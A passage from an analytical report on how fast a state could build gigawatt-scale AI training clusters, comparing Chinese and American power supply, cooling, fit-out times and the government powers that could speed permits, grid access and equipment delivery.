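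Generating 10 GW on site with the same reserve would require about 12 GW of turbines, as much as GE Vernova ships in a year, and about 2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, enough to fill a large interstate pipeline. A government would have to take turbines from other customers, most of whom are building power plants that their own regions need. On-site generation probably stops saving much time above two or three gigawatts, or at a smaller scale for a state that cannot buy from Western manufacturers.

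Less efficient chips bring that limit closer. At the ratios Epoch AI estimates for Horinger, a cluster of Huawei chips with a million H100e of computing power would need about 2.5 to 5 GW of facility power. Supplying that on site would take roughly 90 to 175 small turbines, including a reserve. A state that depended on those chips would do better to draw the power from an existing grid, if it had one with a few gigawatts to spare.

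## Whether China's grid expansion removes the power limit

China used 10,368 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 5 percent more than the year before, according to China Information News (2026). This was more than double American consumption, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). A data center that drew one gigawatt all year would use 8.8 TWh, less than a thousandth of the Chinese total.

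But a cluster needs its gigawatt in one place and at every hour, including hot evenings when air conditioners are running across much of the country. The national total isn't enough to determine whether the grid can supply that.

### How much capacity China has added

The official figures come from the National Energy Administration (NEA), the government's energy agency, and the China Electricity Council, an industry association. The table gives nameplate capacity added, in gigawatts. Some entries are differences between published totals.

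| | 2024 | 2025 | January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar | about 355 | 434 | about 195 |
| Coal, gas, hydro, nuclear and other | at least 45 | about 110 | about 75 |
| Total | over 400 | about 540 | about 270 |

The firmest figures are for 2025. China's National Energy Administration counted 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind added that year (PVTIME, *315GW+119GW*, 2026). Together these made up 80.2 percent of all new capacity (Ding, Sun and Yang, *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%*, 2026), so the total was about 540 GW. Two research groups counted 78 GW of new coal capacity (cited in The Independent, *Why China is building so many coal plants despite its solar*, 2026). That leaves about 30 GW for gas, hydropower, nuclear and smaller sources together.

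The 2024 total of 400 GW comes from *Build AI in America* (2025), in which the American AI developer Anthropic argues for faster permits at home. The figure is consistent with official data. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that wind and solar additions grew by 22 percent in 2025, which implies about 355 GW in 2024. Other plants would have needed to add only about 45 GW to reach 400 GW, and they added more than twice that in 2025. Anthropic's summary loosely describes the additions as "400 gigawatts of power." Most of that capacity was wind and solar, so its average output is far below 400 GW.

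China's installed power capacity has grown more slowly in 2026. It was 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, according to Mysteel's *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts* (2026), and 4,160 GW at the end of October, according to WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). Solar accounts for most of the slowdown. Developers installed 54 percent less solar capacity in the first nine months than a year earlier, after the government changed how it prices renewable electricity, according to pv magazine's *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026).

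In the forecast reported in Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026), the China Electricity Council still expected about 400 GW of additions for the whole year. China could still reach that total, even though only 270 GW had been installed by October, because its developers finish many projects at the end of the year. They added about 140 GW in the last two months of 2025, and a similar rush would bring 2026 to around 410 GW.

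### From nameplate to firm power

Chinese electricity demand reached a record 1,518 GW during the midday peak on July 10, 2026. The country's more than 1,900 GW of renewable capacity, mostly wind and solar, was producing a little over 600 GW at the time, according to Wei (2026), in *全国用电负荷创15.18亿千瓦历史新高*. That is less than a third of capacity, at a time of day that favors solar panels.

Power is harder to supply in the evening because the sun has set and air conditioners are still running. *今年迎峰度夏全国用电负荷三创历史新高* (Liu, 2026) reports an NEA official's warning that hot days without wind and evening peaks without sun could leave some regions short of power. A training cluster also runs through those evenings, so its owner cares much more about firm power than nameplate capacity.

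The conversion has two steps. A plant's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum, so:

average output = nameplate capacity × capacity factor

Firm power is nameplate capacity multiplied by the share that operators can count on during an evening when supply is tight, rather than by the capacity factor. The next table applies both multipliers to the plants China added in 2025.

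| Source | Added | Capacity factor | Average output | Firm share | Firm power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 13% | 41 GW | 0% | 0 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | 22% | 26 GW | 10% | 12 GW |
| Coal | 78 GW | 46% | 36 GW | 90% | 70 GW |
| Gas, hydro, nuclear and other | 30 GW | 40% | 12 GW | 70% | 21 GW |
| Total | 542 GW | 21% | 115 GW | 19% | 103 GW |

The capacity factors for wind and solar are assumptions, but they fit the national data. Wind and solar supplied 22 percent of China's electricity in 2025, or about 260 GW on average. Their combined capacity averaged about 1,625 GW over the year, so they ran at 16 percent of their maximum output. The assumed factors give the same percentage for the whole fleet. The coal figure comes from the first half of 2026, when coal plants made up 31.5 percent of capacity and produced 49.7 percent of the electricity.

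The firm shares are rougher estimates, and slightly different assumptions would change the firm total by about 20 GW. But the China Electricity Council reached a similar result for 2026, forecasting more than 400 GW of new capacity and only about 100 GW of new "effective" capacity (Liao 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*). So firm capacity is a fifth to a quarter of all new capacity.

A year's production of Huawei's AI chips needs roughly 2 to 5 GW of facility power, based on the ratios Epoch AI estimates for Horinger. That is 2 to 5 percent of the firm power China added in 2025.

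Other users also need the new power. Demand in 2026 peaked at 1,557 GW on August 7, according to Xinhua's *全国用电负荷入夏以来第四次创历史新高* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *8月中国用电负荷创历史新高* (2026) puts this about 50 GW above the 2025 peak. If plants added about 100 GW of firm power over the same period, the margin between supply and peak demand grew by around 50 GW, at least ten times what Huawei's chips need.

The weather helped hold down demand. August had more typhoons and heavy rain than the year before, and households used 4 percent less electricity. The NEA had warned in July that a long heat wave could push demand to 1,600 GW. At that level, the margin would have grown by only about 10 GW, less than the error in the estimate. The China Electricity Council had expected peak demand in 2026 to grow about as fast as effective capacity.

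A shortage of this kind would last only hours, though. In August, demand exceeded the 2025 record on just seven days. An operator could slow the chips or start the diesel backup on those evenings and lose very little of the year's computing time.

Outside demand peaks, China has a lot of idle generating capacity. Running its coal plants at 47 percent of capacity instead of 46 would add nearly 13 GW of average output. Christine Shearer of Global Energy Monitor, one of the two groups that counted the coal plants, says in Bloomberg's *China sees record coal plant bids even as usage declines* (2026) that China is building coal capacity far faster than it uses it. The government plans to pay more plants to stand by. Grid operators can also bring plants online quickly. During a cold spell in January 2026, demand rose by 150 GW, about Japan's annual peak, in three days, according to etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：冬季用電負荷首超14億千瓦，單日用電量首破300億千瓦時*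 (2026).

### How the power reaches a site

A Chinese data center normally buys its connection from a provincial grid company. Most belong to one of two state-owned groups, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, but western Inner Mongolia, which includes Horinger and Ulanqab, has a separate company owned by the regional government. The grid company checks whether its lines can carry the new load and runs a high-voltage line to the site's substation. An ordinary factory connection can't carry a gigawatt, so a site of that size probably needs several large transformers and more than one line, in case one fails.

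China moves power between regions on ultra-high-voltage lines, which run at 800,000 volts or more. At twice the voltage, a line needs half the current to carry the same power, so it loses a quarter as much energy to heat. China had 46 such lines by July 2026. West-to-east transmission capacity exceeded 340 GW, according to Wang (2026), *国家能源局：全国用电负荷三创历史新高*.

A data center cannot simply connect to one of these lines partway along its route, because many of them carry direct current and are linked to the ordinary grid by a large converter station at each end. A site in the west would instead draw on the regional grid that feeds the line, using the power before it is sent out of the region.

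This is roughly the idea behind "East Data, West Computing," a national program that since 2022 has steered data centers to designated hubs, several of them in western regions with cheap land and plentiful electricity. Horinger is part of the Inner Mongolian hub. Anthropic cites a news report that China had spent $6.1 billion on the program's data centers in two years. At ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese building costs, that would pay for about one gigawatt of data centers, not counting servers. Private companies have spent more, but such a small sum suggests that the program contributes mainly by choosing places where grid companies and local officials expect large loads.

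Inner Mongolia has power to divert. Ding and colleagues report that it was one of five provinces and regions that each exported more than 100 TWh net in 2025. That is over 11 GW on average, so a site with 1 GW of facility power would use less than a tenth of the region's exports. The customers who now receive that power would have to replace it.

It is much less clear how long a large site waits for a grid connection. Anthropic says construction permits in China typically take three to six months, but its source is a law firm's checklist, which warns that complex projects in major cities can take longer. Getting a construction permit is also separate from getting a grid connection.

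The best evidence on how long a grid connection takes is indirect. Huawei's first building at Horinger was running 20 months after land clearing, and a building at its Wuhu campus took 18 months. The grid connection must have been ready by then, and could have been ready much earlier. But these buildings need only tens of megawatts each, and Huawei may have applied for the connection before it cleared the land. A reasonable guess for a gigawatt in a province that exports power is one to two years from application. It could take a few months where the grid company has already built a large substation for a planned hub.

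The dates on which Z.AI applied for its gigawatt site and first received power would be better evidence than anything now public. A wait of under a year would suggest that the grid hardly limits how fast a cluster can be built, while a wait of three years would suggest that a Chinese site faces much the same power delay as an American one.

### What could still leave a site short

The spare power is often far from the big eastern cities, but distance from users hardly matters for a training cluster. Builders and technicians have to live near the site, which may slow construction in a remote desert. But Horinger and Ulanqab are only a few hours from Beijing by train.

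A government that would rather build in cities can also bring in power from elsewhere. Shanghai generated only 52 percent of the electricity it used in 2025 and drew up to 22 GW from outside, according to Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025 年度）* (2026). Its peak demand was 42 GW. Another gigawatt of demand would matter more there than in Inner Mongolia, because the China Electricity Council expected tight summer supply in eastern provinces, among others. The NEA named Anhui, where Huawei's Wuhu campus stands, as one of five provinces and cities with special plans to protect supply.

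Most of the coal plants that opened in 2025 received their permits in 2022 or 2023, according to The Independent, so a government that ordered a plant for its cluster would wait two or three years. A new ultra-high-voltage line would probably take about as long. If the cluster needed its own plant, these construction times would determine when the cluster could start running.

A state-built cluster in China doesn't need a new power plant of its own, because so many are already on the way. China opened an average of 6.5 GW of coal plants a month in 2025 and started building another 83 GW. The government could give the cluster the output of whichever plants opened next. Fewer may open later in the decade, since officials issued permits for only 45 GW in 2025, the least since 2021. Local equipment, such as transformers, is more likely to delay a site than generation is. China has large transformer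 factories, so an embargo would hurt it less than most countries.

Other industries increasingly compete for power. Internet data services used 89 TWh of electricity in the first ten months of 2026, 41 percent more than a year earlier, according to etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：10月全社會用電量同比增速回升至1.6%* (2026). That is an average of 12 GW, about 3.5 GW of it new. Over the same period, charging stations for electric vehicles added about 7.4 GW, and makers of high-tech goods and equipment added about 11.5 GW.

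By these figures, car chargers and factories used more of the new power than data centers did, but the grid still met another 3.5 GW of average data center demand within a year. That is close to what a year's output of Huawei's chips needs, although the 3.5 GW includes ordinary data centers. According to Wang, no region had rationed electricity or asked users to cut back that summer by the end of July.

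Competition for power could get worse. ITHome's *截至 10 月底，我国累计发电装机容量同比增长 10.9%* reports that an NEA official expects national demand to grow by about 600 TWh a year until 2030, partly because of computing. That adds an average load of about 68 GW each year. The agency wants supply to exceed peak demand by 10 percent by 2030. In 2021 and 2022, power shortages made some factories stop work, and one city imposed rolling blackouts. In a similar shortage, a government could still power its cluster by cutting off other users, but it would have to accept the lost production.

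Inefficient chips are the most serious problem in the long run, but they make little difference for one cluster. A cluster of Huawei chips equivalent to a million H100s could need 5 GW. A single province might struggle to deliver that much, and the government might have to split the cluster between sites. Nationally, 5 GW would still be a few percent of the firm power China adds in one year.

China could have a large supply of chips but a shortage of power in 2030 if Huawei's production grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario and its chips don't become more efficient. In that scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in a year. At Horinger's current 2.1 kW per H100e, those chips would need 25 to 38 GW of IT power, or 30 to 57 GW of facility power. That could take up all the growth in the margin in a year like 2026. Huawei's chips should be more efficient by 2030, however, which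 would reduce the power they need.

### Compared with the United States

Anthropic estimates that the United States added roughly 40 GW of generating capacity in 2024, excluding storage, about a tenth as much as China. Part of the difference is size, since China uses more than twice as much electricity, but China is still expanding its system several times faster in proportion.

The United States also has more new chips to power, which widens the gap. Nvidia's 2026 output needs around 20 GW of IT power, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of high-performance AI computing at about 75 percent in 2025. If three-quarters of the new chips go to American sites, they need about 15 GW of IT power, or roughly 20 GW of facility power. That is half the nameplate capacity the United States added in 2024. Huawei's chips need less than 1 percent of the capacity China added in 2025.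 Even if Anthropic overstated the difference to make its case for faster permits, correcting for that would probably not close the gap.

China and the United States differ even more in building transmission lines than in building power plants. China built 47,529 km (about 29,500 miles) of line at 220,000 volts or above in 2025, according to Ding and colleagues. The United States built 55 miles of new high-voltage line in 2023, according to a count Anthropic cites, down from an average of 1,700 miles a year between 2010 and 2014. Comparing these figures exaggerates the difference, because the American count has a higher voltage cutoff and 2023 was an unusually poor year. But Anthropic also reports that new American transmission projects since 2005 have taken more than ten years on average to complete.

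Some people think American power is less scarce than these comparisons suggest. Gillett attributes the problem to delivering power rather than to a lack of supply. Phantom projects, which are unlikely to be built, inflate the queues for grid connections, and xAI avoided the wait for the grid by using its own turbines. A data center also needs less new capacity if it agrees to cut its power use on the few days a year when the grid is most strained.

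These arguments are persuasive for a single priority project but weaker for the American industry as a whole, which needs about 20 GW in a year and keeps running into the same shortages of lines, transformers and turbines. Either government could probably find one gigawatt if it wanted to. China's advantage is that it could find ten without taking much from other users.

The measured build times don't yet show a large Chinese lead. Horinger's first building opened only about five months sooner than the average American site that relied on the grid. But Huawei may not have been hurrying, so a Chinese crash program could well be faster.

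## Cooling, fit-out and testing

Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. A site with 1 GW of IT power therefore needs a cooling system that can remove 1 GW of heat at any hour.

### From the chip to the open air

Coolant flows through narrow channels in a metal plate on each processor, called a cold plate, and carries heat out of the rack to a coolant distribution unit. This unit has pumps and a heat exchanger, which transfers the heat to a separate water loop without mixing the two liquids. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a factory-built unit of about 2 MW, so a gigawatt would need 500 of them plus spares. Fans remove the heat from parts that have no cold plate.

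The water then carries the heat outdoors. If it warms by 10°C on its way through the building, each tonne carries about 42 megajoules, so removing a gigawatt of heat takes 24 tonnes of water a second. That is the flow of a small river, which helps explain why pipework is such a large part of the job.

Outdoors, an air-cooled chiller can make the water colder than the surrounding air. A dry cooler only blows air over the pipes, as a car radiator does. An evaporative tower lets some of the water evaporate, which cools the rest. The table gives rough figures for a gigawatt of heat.

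| Equipment | Water lost | Electricity at full load | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Almost none | 200–330 MW | Needs the most power on the hottest days |
| Dry cooler | Almost none | 20–50 MW | Cannot cool water below the air temperature |
| Evaporative tower without a chiller | At least 36,000 cubic meters a day | 10–30 MW | Needs a large water supply and works poorly in humid air |

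Chillers are the safest choice in a hot climate, but a site that depends on them needs up to a third more generating capacity. Dry coolers avoid this if the chips can tolerate warm water. On a 35°C day, a dry cooler can supply water at about 40 to 45°C, which the newest liquid-cooled racks can accept but many older ones can't. An evaporative cooling tower could cool the water to about 28°C on the same day at 40 percent humidity. Dry coolers suit Inner Mongolia well because it is cold for much of the year and short of water. In the Gulf, where summer air can pass 45°C, a builder would probably need chillers.

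A site beside a large river could pump river water through its heat exchangers and return it warm, as many power plants do. This would need far less outdoor equipment. Epoch AI notes that the practice can harm wildlife and that American law regulates it, but a government in a hurry might accept the harm.

xAI's choices in Memphis suggest that a builder can start with whatever arrives first. Colossus 1 opened with air-cooled chillers, and Epoch AI saw cooling towers replace all of them between September 2025 and February 2026. At Colossus 2, the first cluster also used chillers. xAI then added an array of dry coolers, which was under construction after October 2025 and running by April 6, 2026.

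### Chillers and water for a gigawatt

On September 8, 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 and estimated that they could support 200 MW. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* had counted 119 about two weeks earlier and reached the same capacity. At that ratio:

200 MW ÷ 121 ≈ 1.65 MW per chiller

1,000 MW ÷ 1.65 MW ≈ 605 chillers

The count is reliable, but the capacity of each chiller is an estimate. If that estimate is off by as much as the cooling model has been in past tests, a gigawatt would need between about 470 and 710 chillers. With room for air to flow between them, 600 chillers would cover around 12 acres, a small part of a site the size of Abilene. Packing them closer would save land, but one unit could draw in another's hot exhaust, which Bontigui and colleagues say can happen when hundreds of units stand together.

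Cooling towers remove the same amount of heat with far fewer machines. In an example from Epoch AI, seven towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, can remove about 210 MW of heat. At that rate, removing a gigawatt would take about 33 towers.

The towers need a lot of water, however. Evaporating a kilogram of warm water takes about 2.4 megajoules, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megajoules a second:

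1,000 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 417 kg of water a second

417 kg × 86,400 seconds ≈ 36 million kg a day, or 36,000 cubic meters

The supply has to be larger, perhaps 45,000 to 54,000 cubic meters, because minerals build up in the remaining water and operators have to drain some of it. Over a year at full load, evaporation alone would use about 3.5 billion gallons, a fifth of the 17.4 billion that Epoch AI says all American data centers used directly in 2023.

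Treated wastewater can replace drinking water for cooling. xAI committed to an $80 million wastewater recycling plant in Memphis, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*. But a recycling plant is another construction project, so a builder short of time would probably use air cooling first.

### After the roof is on

Once the building keeps out the rain, electricians and pipefitters can work inside it at the same time. The electricians install transformers and switchgear (cabinets of heavy switches and circuit breakers that route power and isolate faults). They also install batteries that can carry the load for a few minutes until any backup generators start. The pipefitters connect the coolant distribution units to the outdoor equipment.

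Crews then fill the pipes, check for leaks and flush out the dirt. The channels in a cold plate are less than a millimeter wide, so a little welding debris can block one and overheat the chip. *Liquid cooling supply chain demands mean building past forecasts* (Stevens, 2026) lists coolant cleanliness among the parts of the business that denser racks are changing. Crews can't flush a hall until its pipes are installed, but they can flush one hall while piping the next.

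Engineers test the power and cooling with load banks, which are electric heaters that draw as much power as the servers would. They also cut the main supply to see whether the backup works. In *How Giga Builds AI-Ready Data Centers*, Giga Energy, which sells prefabricated sites, describes running these tests in the same three weeks as it connects power, cooling and fiber. That is a sales document, but the overlap is plausible because engineers can test each system as soon as it is connected.

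Technicians install the racks last. They connect them to power, coolant and the network, then check for bad cables and faulty chips. The first training jobs also serve as a test, since one bad link can hold up thousands of chips.

Racks can go in quickly. Lockwood relays Nvidia's statement that training at Colossus 1 started 19 days after the first rack arrived. Training could have started on a small part of the cluster, but according to Epoch AI, the site grew from 35 to 139 MW of IT power in 22 days, so most of the racks probably went in at a similar pace. Abilene's first building took about three months from its first chips to full operation.

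The table combines these steps for a single hall. Builders rarely publish times for flushing and load tests, so those figures are rough estimates.

| Step | Time | Work that can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical and mechanical fit-out | 2.5–5.5 months | Rack assembly at the factory; the next building's shell |
| Leak checks and flushing | 1–3 weeks | Electrical tests |
| Load and backup tests | 2–4 weeks | Network cabling |
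| Racks, cables and network tests | 3 weeks to 3 months | Fit-out of the next hall |

The fit-out times come from a model by Bontigui and colleagues, which gives 5.5 months for conventional construction. That is close to Epoch AI's default of 150 days from finished roof to first operation. Epoch AI's figure also covers racks and network, so it assumes that much of the work overlaps. Late power can make the wait much longer. One of Meta's tents at Prometheus had a roof by October 14, 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to start operating on November 30, 2026, 412 days later.

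### What factory-built parts and tents have saved

Builders can shorten the work on site by moving some of it to a factory. According to Bontigui and colleagues, factory-built electrical rooms cut fit-out from 5.5 months to 2.5, and wider use of modules takes seven to nine months off the whole project. These figures come from a model, though, and a large seller of such equipment helped with the research. Bisnow's *With Speed At A Premium, Big Tech Data Centers Are Going Modular* reports that few of the largest sites are fully modular. Most use prefabricated parts in a building that crews still assemble on site.

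Shell construction is better documented. At Abilene, a factory made about 672 wall panels for each building in under 40 days. Crews put up 15 to 20 panels a day, and each shell was weatherproof in less than eight weeks. QTS, a data center developer, took about 11 months to deliver the buildings for a 420 MW phase in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. An older two-story design in Virginia took 18 to 20 months, even with factory-made concrete walls. Much of the time saved seems to come from choosing a simple one-story building, which needs no special technology.

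Meta's tents take about three months to put up, compared with two to three years for its earlier buildings in New Albany, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers*. That compares an enclosure with a finished data center, though, and the tents do not look any faster than Abilene's shells, which took eight weeks. Epoch AI judged that five of the tents were structurally complete on May 18, 2026, and an infrared video showed four running on August 31, so the tents themselves had stopped limiting the schedule more than three months earlier.

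Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that Meta's tents have prefabricated power and cooling modules but no backup diesel generators. Leaving out the generators may have saved more time. A hospital's computers need backup power, but a training run can survive a power cut because the operator regularly saves its progress and can restart from the last saved point.

Under Amazon's Project Houdini, data halls would arrive from a factory with racks and wiring already in place. Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s internal Project Houdini aims to cut data center construction* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that this could cut server installation from 15 weeks to two or three and save up to 50,000 hours of electricians' work per data center. These figures are targets from internal documents, and Amazon had not officially confirmed the project when Shih's *Amazon’s Project Houdini reported to be underway*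 (2026) appeared in April, so it is too early to count the savings.

Rented chillers have worked, at least on a small scale. Introl says that xAI leased about a quarter of America's mobile cooling capacity for the first phase of Colossus 1. Introl sells data center services and is a weak source for a national total. If the claim is right, the national fleet could cool only about 560 MW, even assuming that rented units cooled the whole 139 MW cluster. A government could rent enough cooling to open its first halls early, but it would have to buy most of the cooling for a gigawatt cluster.

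### Waiting for equipment and electricians

Cooling equipment is easier to get than most of the electrical equipment. *Supply chain* (2026), by the construction consultancy Linesight, puts the wait for mechanical equipment such as chillers at roughly 26 to 40 weeks in the United States and Canada. Prefabricated mechanical modules take about 38 weeks, which is probably the best guide to the wait for a large order of coolant distribution units. Linesight finds the market more balanced in Asia and the Gulf, where waits are as short as 21 weeks for indoor air-cooling units. China makes most of the world's air conditioners, so an embargo would probably hurt its supply of cooling equipment less than its supply of chips.

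Estimates for switchgear vary more. Linesight puts lead times in most of the North American market at a little over 30 to 40 weeks, while McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* says medium-voltage units can take up to 80. They could both be right, since Linesight is describing typical orders and McKinsey the slowest ones. In July 2026 The Next Web described switchgear as "effectively spoken for." A new customer without a place in any factory's schedule should plan for a wait closer to 80 weeks.

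Large diesel generators take 100 to 105 weeks to be delivered in the Americas and 85 to 90 in Asia and the Gulf. This is the longest wait on Linesight's lists, but a builder can do without them, as Meta did with its tents. If a state copied a normal commercial design, it could lose a year waiting for equipment that its training cluster doesn't need.

Skilled labor is harder to do without. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that electricians do 30 to 40 percent of the work on a data center, and they expect a national shortage to emerge in 2027. A traditional apprenticeship takes four years. Meta offers a four-week course, according to Business Report's *The AI data center boom is sparking fierce competition for skilled labor*, though unions argue that apprenticeships produce more well-rounded workers. A short course may be enough for people who repeat one task under supervision, which is another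 reason to use identical halls and factory-made parts.

A single well-funded project can still find workers. Abilene needed more than 9,000 people at its peak, and its developer, Crusoe, raised wages by 30 percent to attract them. If electricians made up the same share of workers as of hours, that was around 2,700 to 3,600 electricians, or 4 to 5 percent of the 71,000 in Texas. In KSAT's *Data center boom strains Texas homebuilders’ need for electricians* (2026), a local homebuilder says his houses now take two months longer because the site pays electricians double what his subcontractors can. There is clearer evidence that the shortage delayed the houses than that it delayed the data center. A government could outbid other employers in the same way, but it would be harder to staff ten gigawatt-scale sites at once.

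### The shortest realistic time

If a state already has power, chips, a suitable building and all the equipment, fit-out with factory-built parts would take two and a half months, and flushing, tests and rack installation would take about six weeks more. The total matches xAI's 122 days at Colossus 1, so four months is a reasonable minimum for the first 100 to 150 MW. Starting from bare ground would add three or four months for foundations and a simple shell, bringing the total to seven or eight months. No large site in Epoch AI's records has opened from bare ground that quickly.

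If the state has to order its chillers and switchgear on the first day, it can work on the shell while it waits for them. Delivery typically takes six to nine months, and installing and testing the last deliveries takes about three more, so the first hall would open after nine to 12 months. If the switchgear took 80 weeks to arrive, the hall would open after around 21 months.

Reaching a full gigawatt takes longer because crews must repeat the work in many halls. Colossus 2 grew fastest between April and June 2026, when Epoch AI estimates that it added 456 MW of IT power in ten weeks. A builder who opened a first 139 MW in four months and then matched that ten-week pace would reach 1 GW of IT power in eight or nine months in total. More crews could shorten this, but the pace at Colossus 2 already depended on work begun months earlier.

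A government that finished its data halls in advance would have only the racks and network left to install, so its first chips could be training within about three weeks of delivery.

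## What a government can take over, order or waive

Much of the wait for a large data center is for permission. A government can grant that permission itself or change the law to remove the requirement, but it can't make a factory produce a transformer in a week. The table gives rough judgments of how much a determined government could shorten each delay for one American site.

| Cause of delay | Usual wait | Wait if the government uses all its powers |
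|---|---|---|
| Land | Months | Weeks |
| Zoning and environmental review | One to several years | Weeks to months |
| Lawsuits | Months to years | None, if the legislature bars them |
| Place in the grid queue | 1–3 years, longer in crowded regions | Days |
| Large transformers | About two and a half years | Months, if another customer's units fit |
| Large gas turbines | Up to five years | Months, if another customer's units fit |
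| Fit-out, tests and racks | Four to ten months | About four months |

The time saved by each measure cannot simply be added together, because some delays overlap. According to Anthropic, builders need almost every approval except the grid connection before construction can start, and construction then takes 18 to 24 months. If the approvals took 24 months, the site would be finished after 42 to 48 months. Without them, construction could end in month 18 to 24, but a transformer ordered on the first day with a 128-week wait would arrive in month 29. Removing the 24 months of approvals would therefore save only 13 to 19 months.

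### Land, permits and lawsuits

Land is the easiest delay to remove. Under a 1931 law, the US federal government can take ownership of a property as soon as it files a declaration in court and deposits its own estimate of the price. The owner can dispute the price afterward. The Army used this power in the autumn of 1942 to take nearly 60,000 acres around Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for the atomic bomb project, and some families had only a few weeks to leave. A site the size of the Abilene data center needs less than 2 percent of that area, so a government could probably find a willing seller.

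To speed up permitting, Anthropic recommends building on federal land, where state and local zoning rules do not apply. The project then needs a federal environmental review, which can take years, but the government has much more control over that review than over a county zoning board. It could review the general effects of data centers before choosing a site, leaving only the local questions for later. Some federal rules are harder to waive. Anthropic warns that the laws on clean water and historic sites may lack a national security exemption that clearly covers AI, so it suggests choosing land where those laws cause few problems.

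President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), takes a similar approach. It covers projects that add more than 100 MW of electrical load for AI, along with the power equipment and chips they depend on. Agencies must look for types of work they can exempt from detailed environmental review. Federal aid worth less than half a project's cost will normally not trigger a review. Wildlife officials are to do one assessment of common construction work to cover the next ten years. The military can lease out land on its bases.

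All of this has to stay within existing law. The order doesn't let a builder bypass a state utility commission, skip a grid queue, or take a turbine that another customer has already ordered.

Progress on federal land has been slow so far. The Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (April 2025) set a target of starting operations by the end of 2027. In November 2025 the department asked for offers for one of the sites, a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. It announced the developer in July 2026, almost 16 months after publishing the list of sites. xAI took about as long to go from clearing land to 946 MW of IT power at Colossus 2.

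The Paducah campus is to have 1.8 GW of facility power. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the end of construction in 2031, while the companies' statement in Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* gives 2032. Both dates are for the whole campus, so they don't rule out meeting the 2027 target for first operations. But Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power agreement, even though the land is federal.

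Other sites on the list are further behind. At Savannah River in South Carolina, the NNSA, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, has chosen a developer to negotiate with but has not awarded a final lease. These projects are poor evidence of how fast a government could build in an emergency, because the department spent much of the time finding private companies to pay for the work. A government building its own cluster could skip that step.

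An executive order can't stop a lawsuit. The Justice Department failed to end the case against xAI's turbines in Mississippi by calling them a matter of national security. Congress has more power, as it showed with the Mountain Valley Pipeline, a gas line through West Virginia and Virginia that court challenges had held up for years. In June 2023 Congress approved the pipeline's remaining permits and barred most courts from reviewing them, and gas was flowing a year later. The line can carry about two billion cubic feet a day, enough to fuel nine gigawatt-scale sites with their own turbines.

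### Orders to the grid

American emergency powers over electricity work much faster than the permit system. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order plants to run during a shortage. The Texas grid operator applied for an order on January 24, 2026, as a winter storm approached, and received it the same day, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The order allowed the operator to call on backup generators at data centers as a last resort. A day later, the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Amid Winter Storm Fern* (2026) announced an order that let the Mid-Atlantic operator run certain plants regardless of limits in environmental permits or state law.

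On January 26 the Department of Energy (2026) also let the Mid-Atlantic grid operator call on backup generators at data centers, so that those data centers would stop drawing power from the grid. Bisnow reports that neither operator asked data centers to run them. A government could use the same kind of authority to help a cluster, by letting the cluster's turbines run without permits or by keeping an old power plant open to supply it. The department has already used repeated 90-day orders, starting in May 2025, to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which has about 1.4 GW of capacity, running for the general grid past its planned closing date.

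That gigawatt required no new turbines, but the order did require at least a formal emergency, and a court might not accept that one computer cluster qualifies. The order also doesn't provide a power line from the plant to the cluster.

Anthropic suggests that the Energy Department build transmission lines jointly with private companies, using a legal power that lets it approve a route in place of state regulators. The best-known version of that power covers only parts of the West and the southern plains, though a 2021 law gives the department a similar one. Anthropic also says that, as a last resort, the government could require a utility to connect a project critical to national security. A new line would still need transformers at both ends, which these powers do not supply.

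Officials in the United Arab Emirates can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. An American project may have to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators and local governments. Yet the same study estimates that once a project has its main approvals, the UAE is only two months faster than the United States, so control of the utilities does not seem to save much time at that stage. It may save more before the approvals.

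China's government has similar control over its grid companies. It also limits how many days cities may spend processing construction permits, and local governments have a financial reason to approve projects because they depend on revenue from land leases and construction. Anthropic says many local officials also skirt environmental reviews. A Chinese crash program would therefore have less paperwork to remove than an American one and would gain less from removing it.

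### Priority at the factory

A government can supply a single site even if the factory can't increase its output. The site needs only the next few units off the line, and the government can order the factory to send them there instead of to another customer.

The United States has usually done this through the Defense Production Act of 1950, which has let presidents require companies to fill government orders before any others. The Pentagon has placed around 300,000 such priority orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies. The government used the act in January 2001 to make gas suppliers keep selling to a nearly bankrupt California utility, and in 2020 to give vaccine makers priority for materials. It is hard to know how much time these orders saved, because nobody can observe how long the deliveries would have taken without them.

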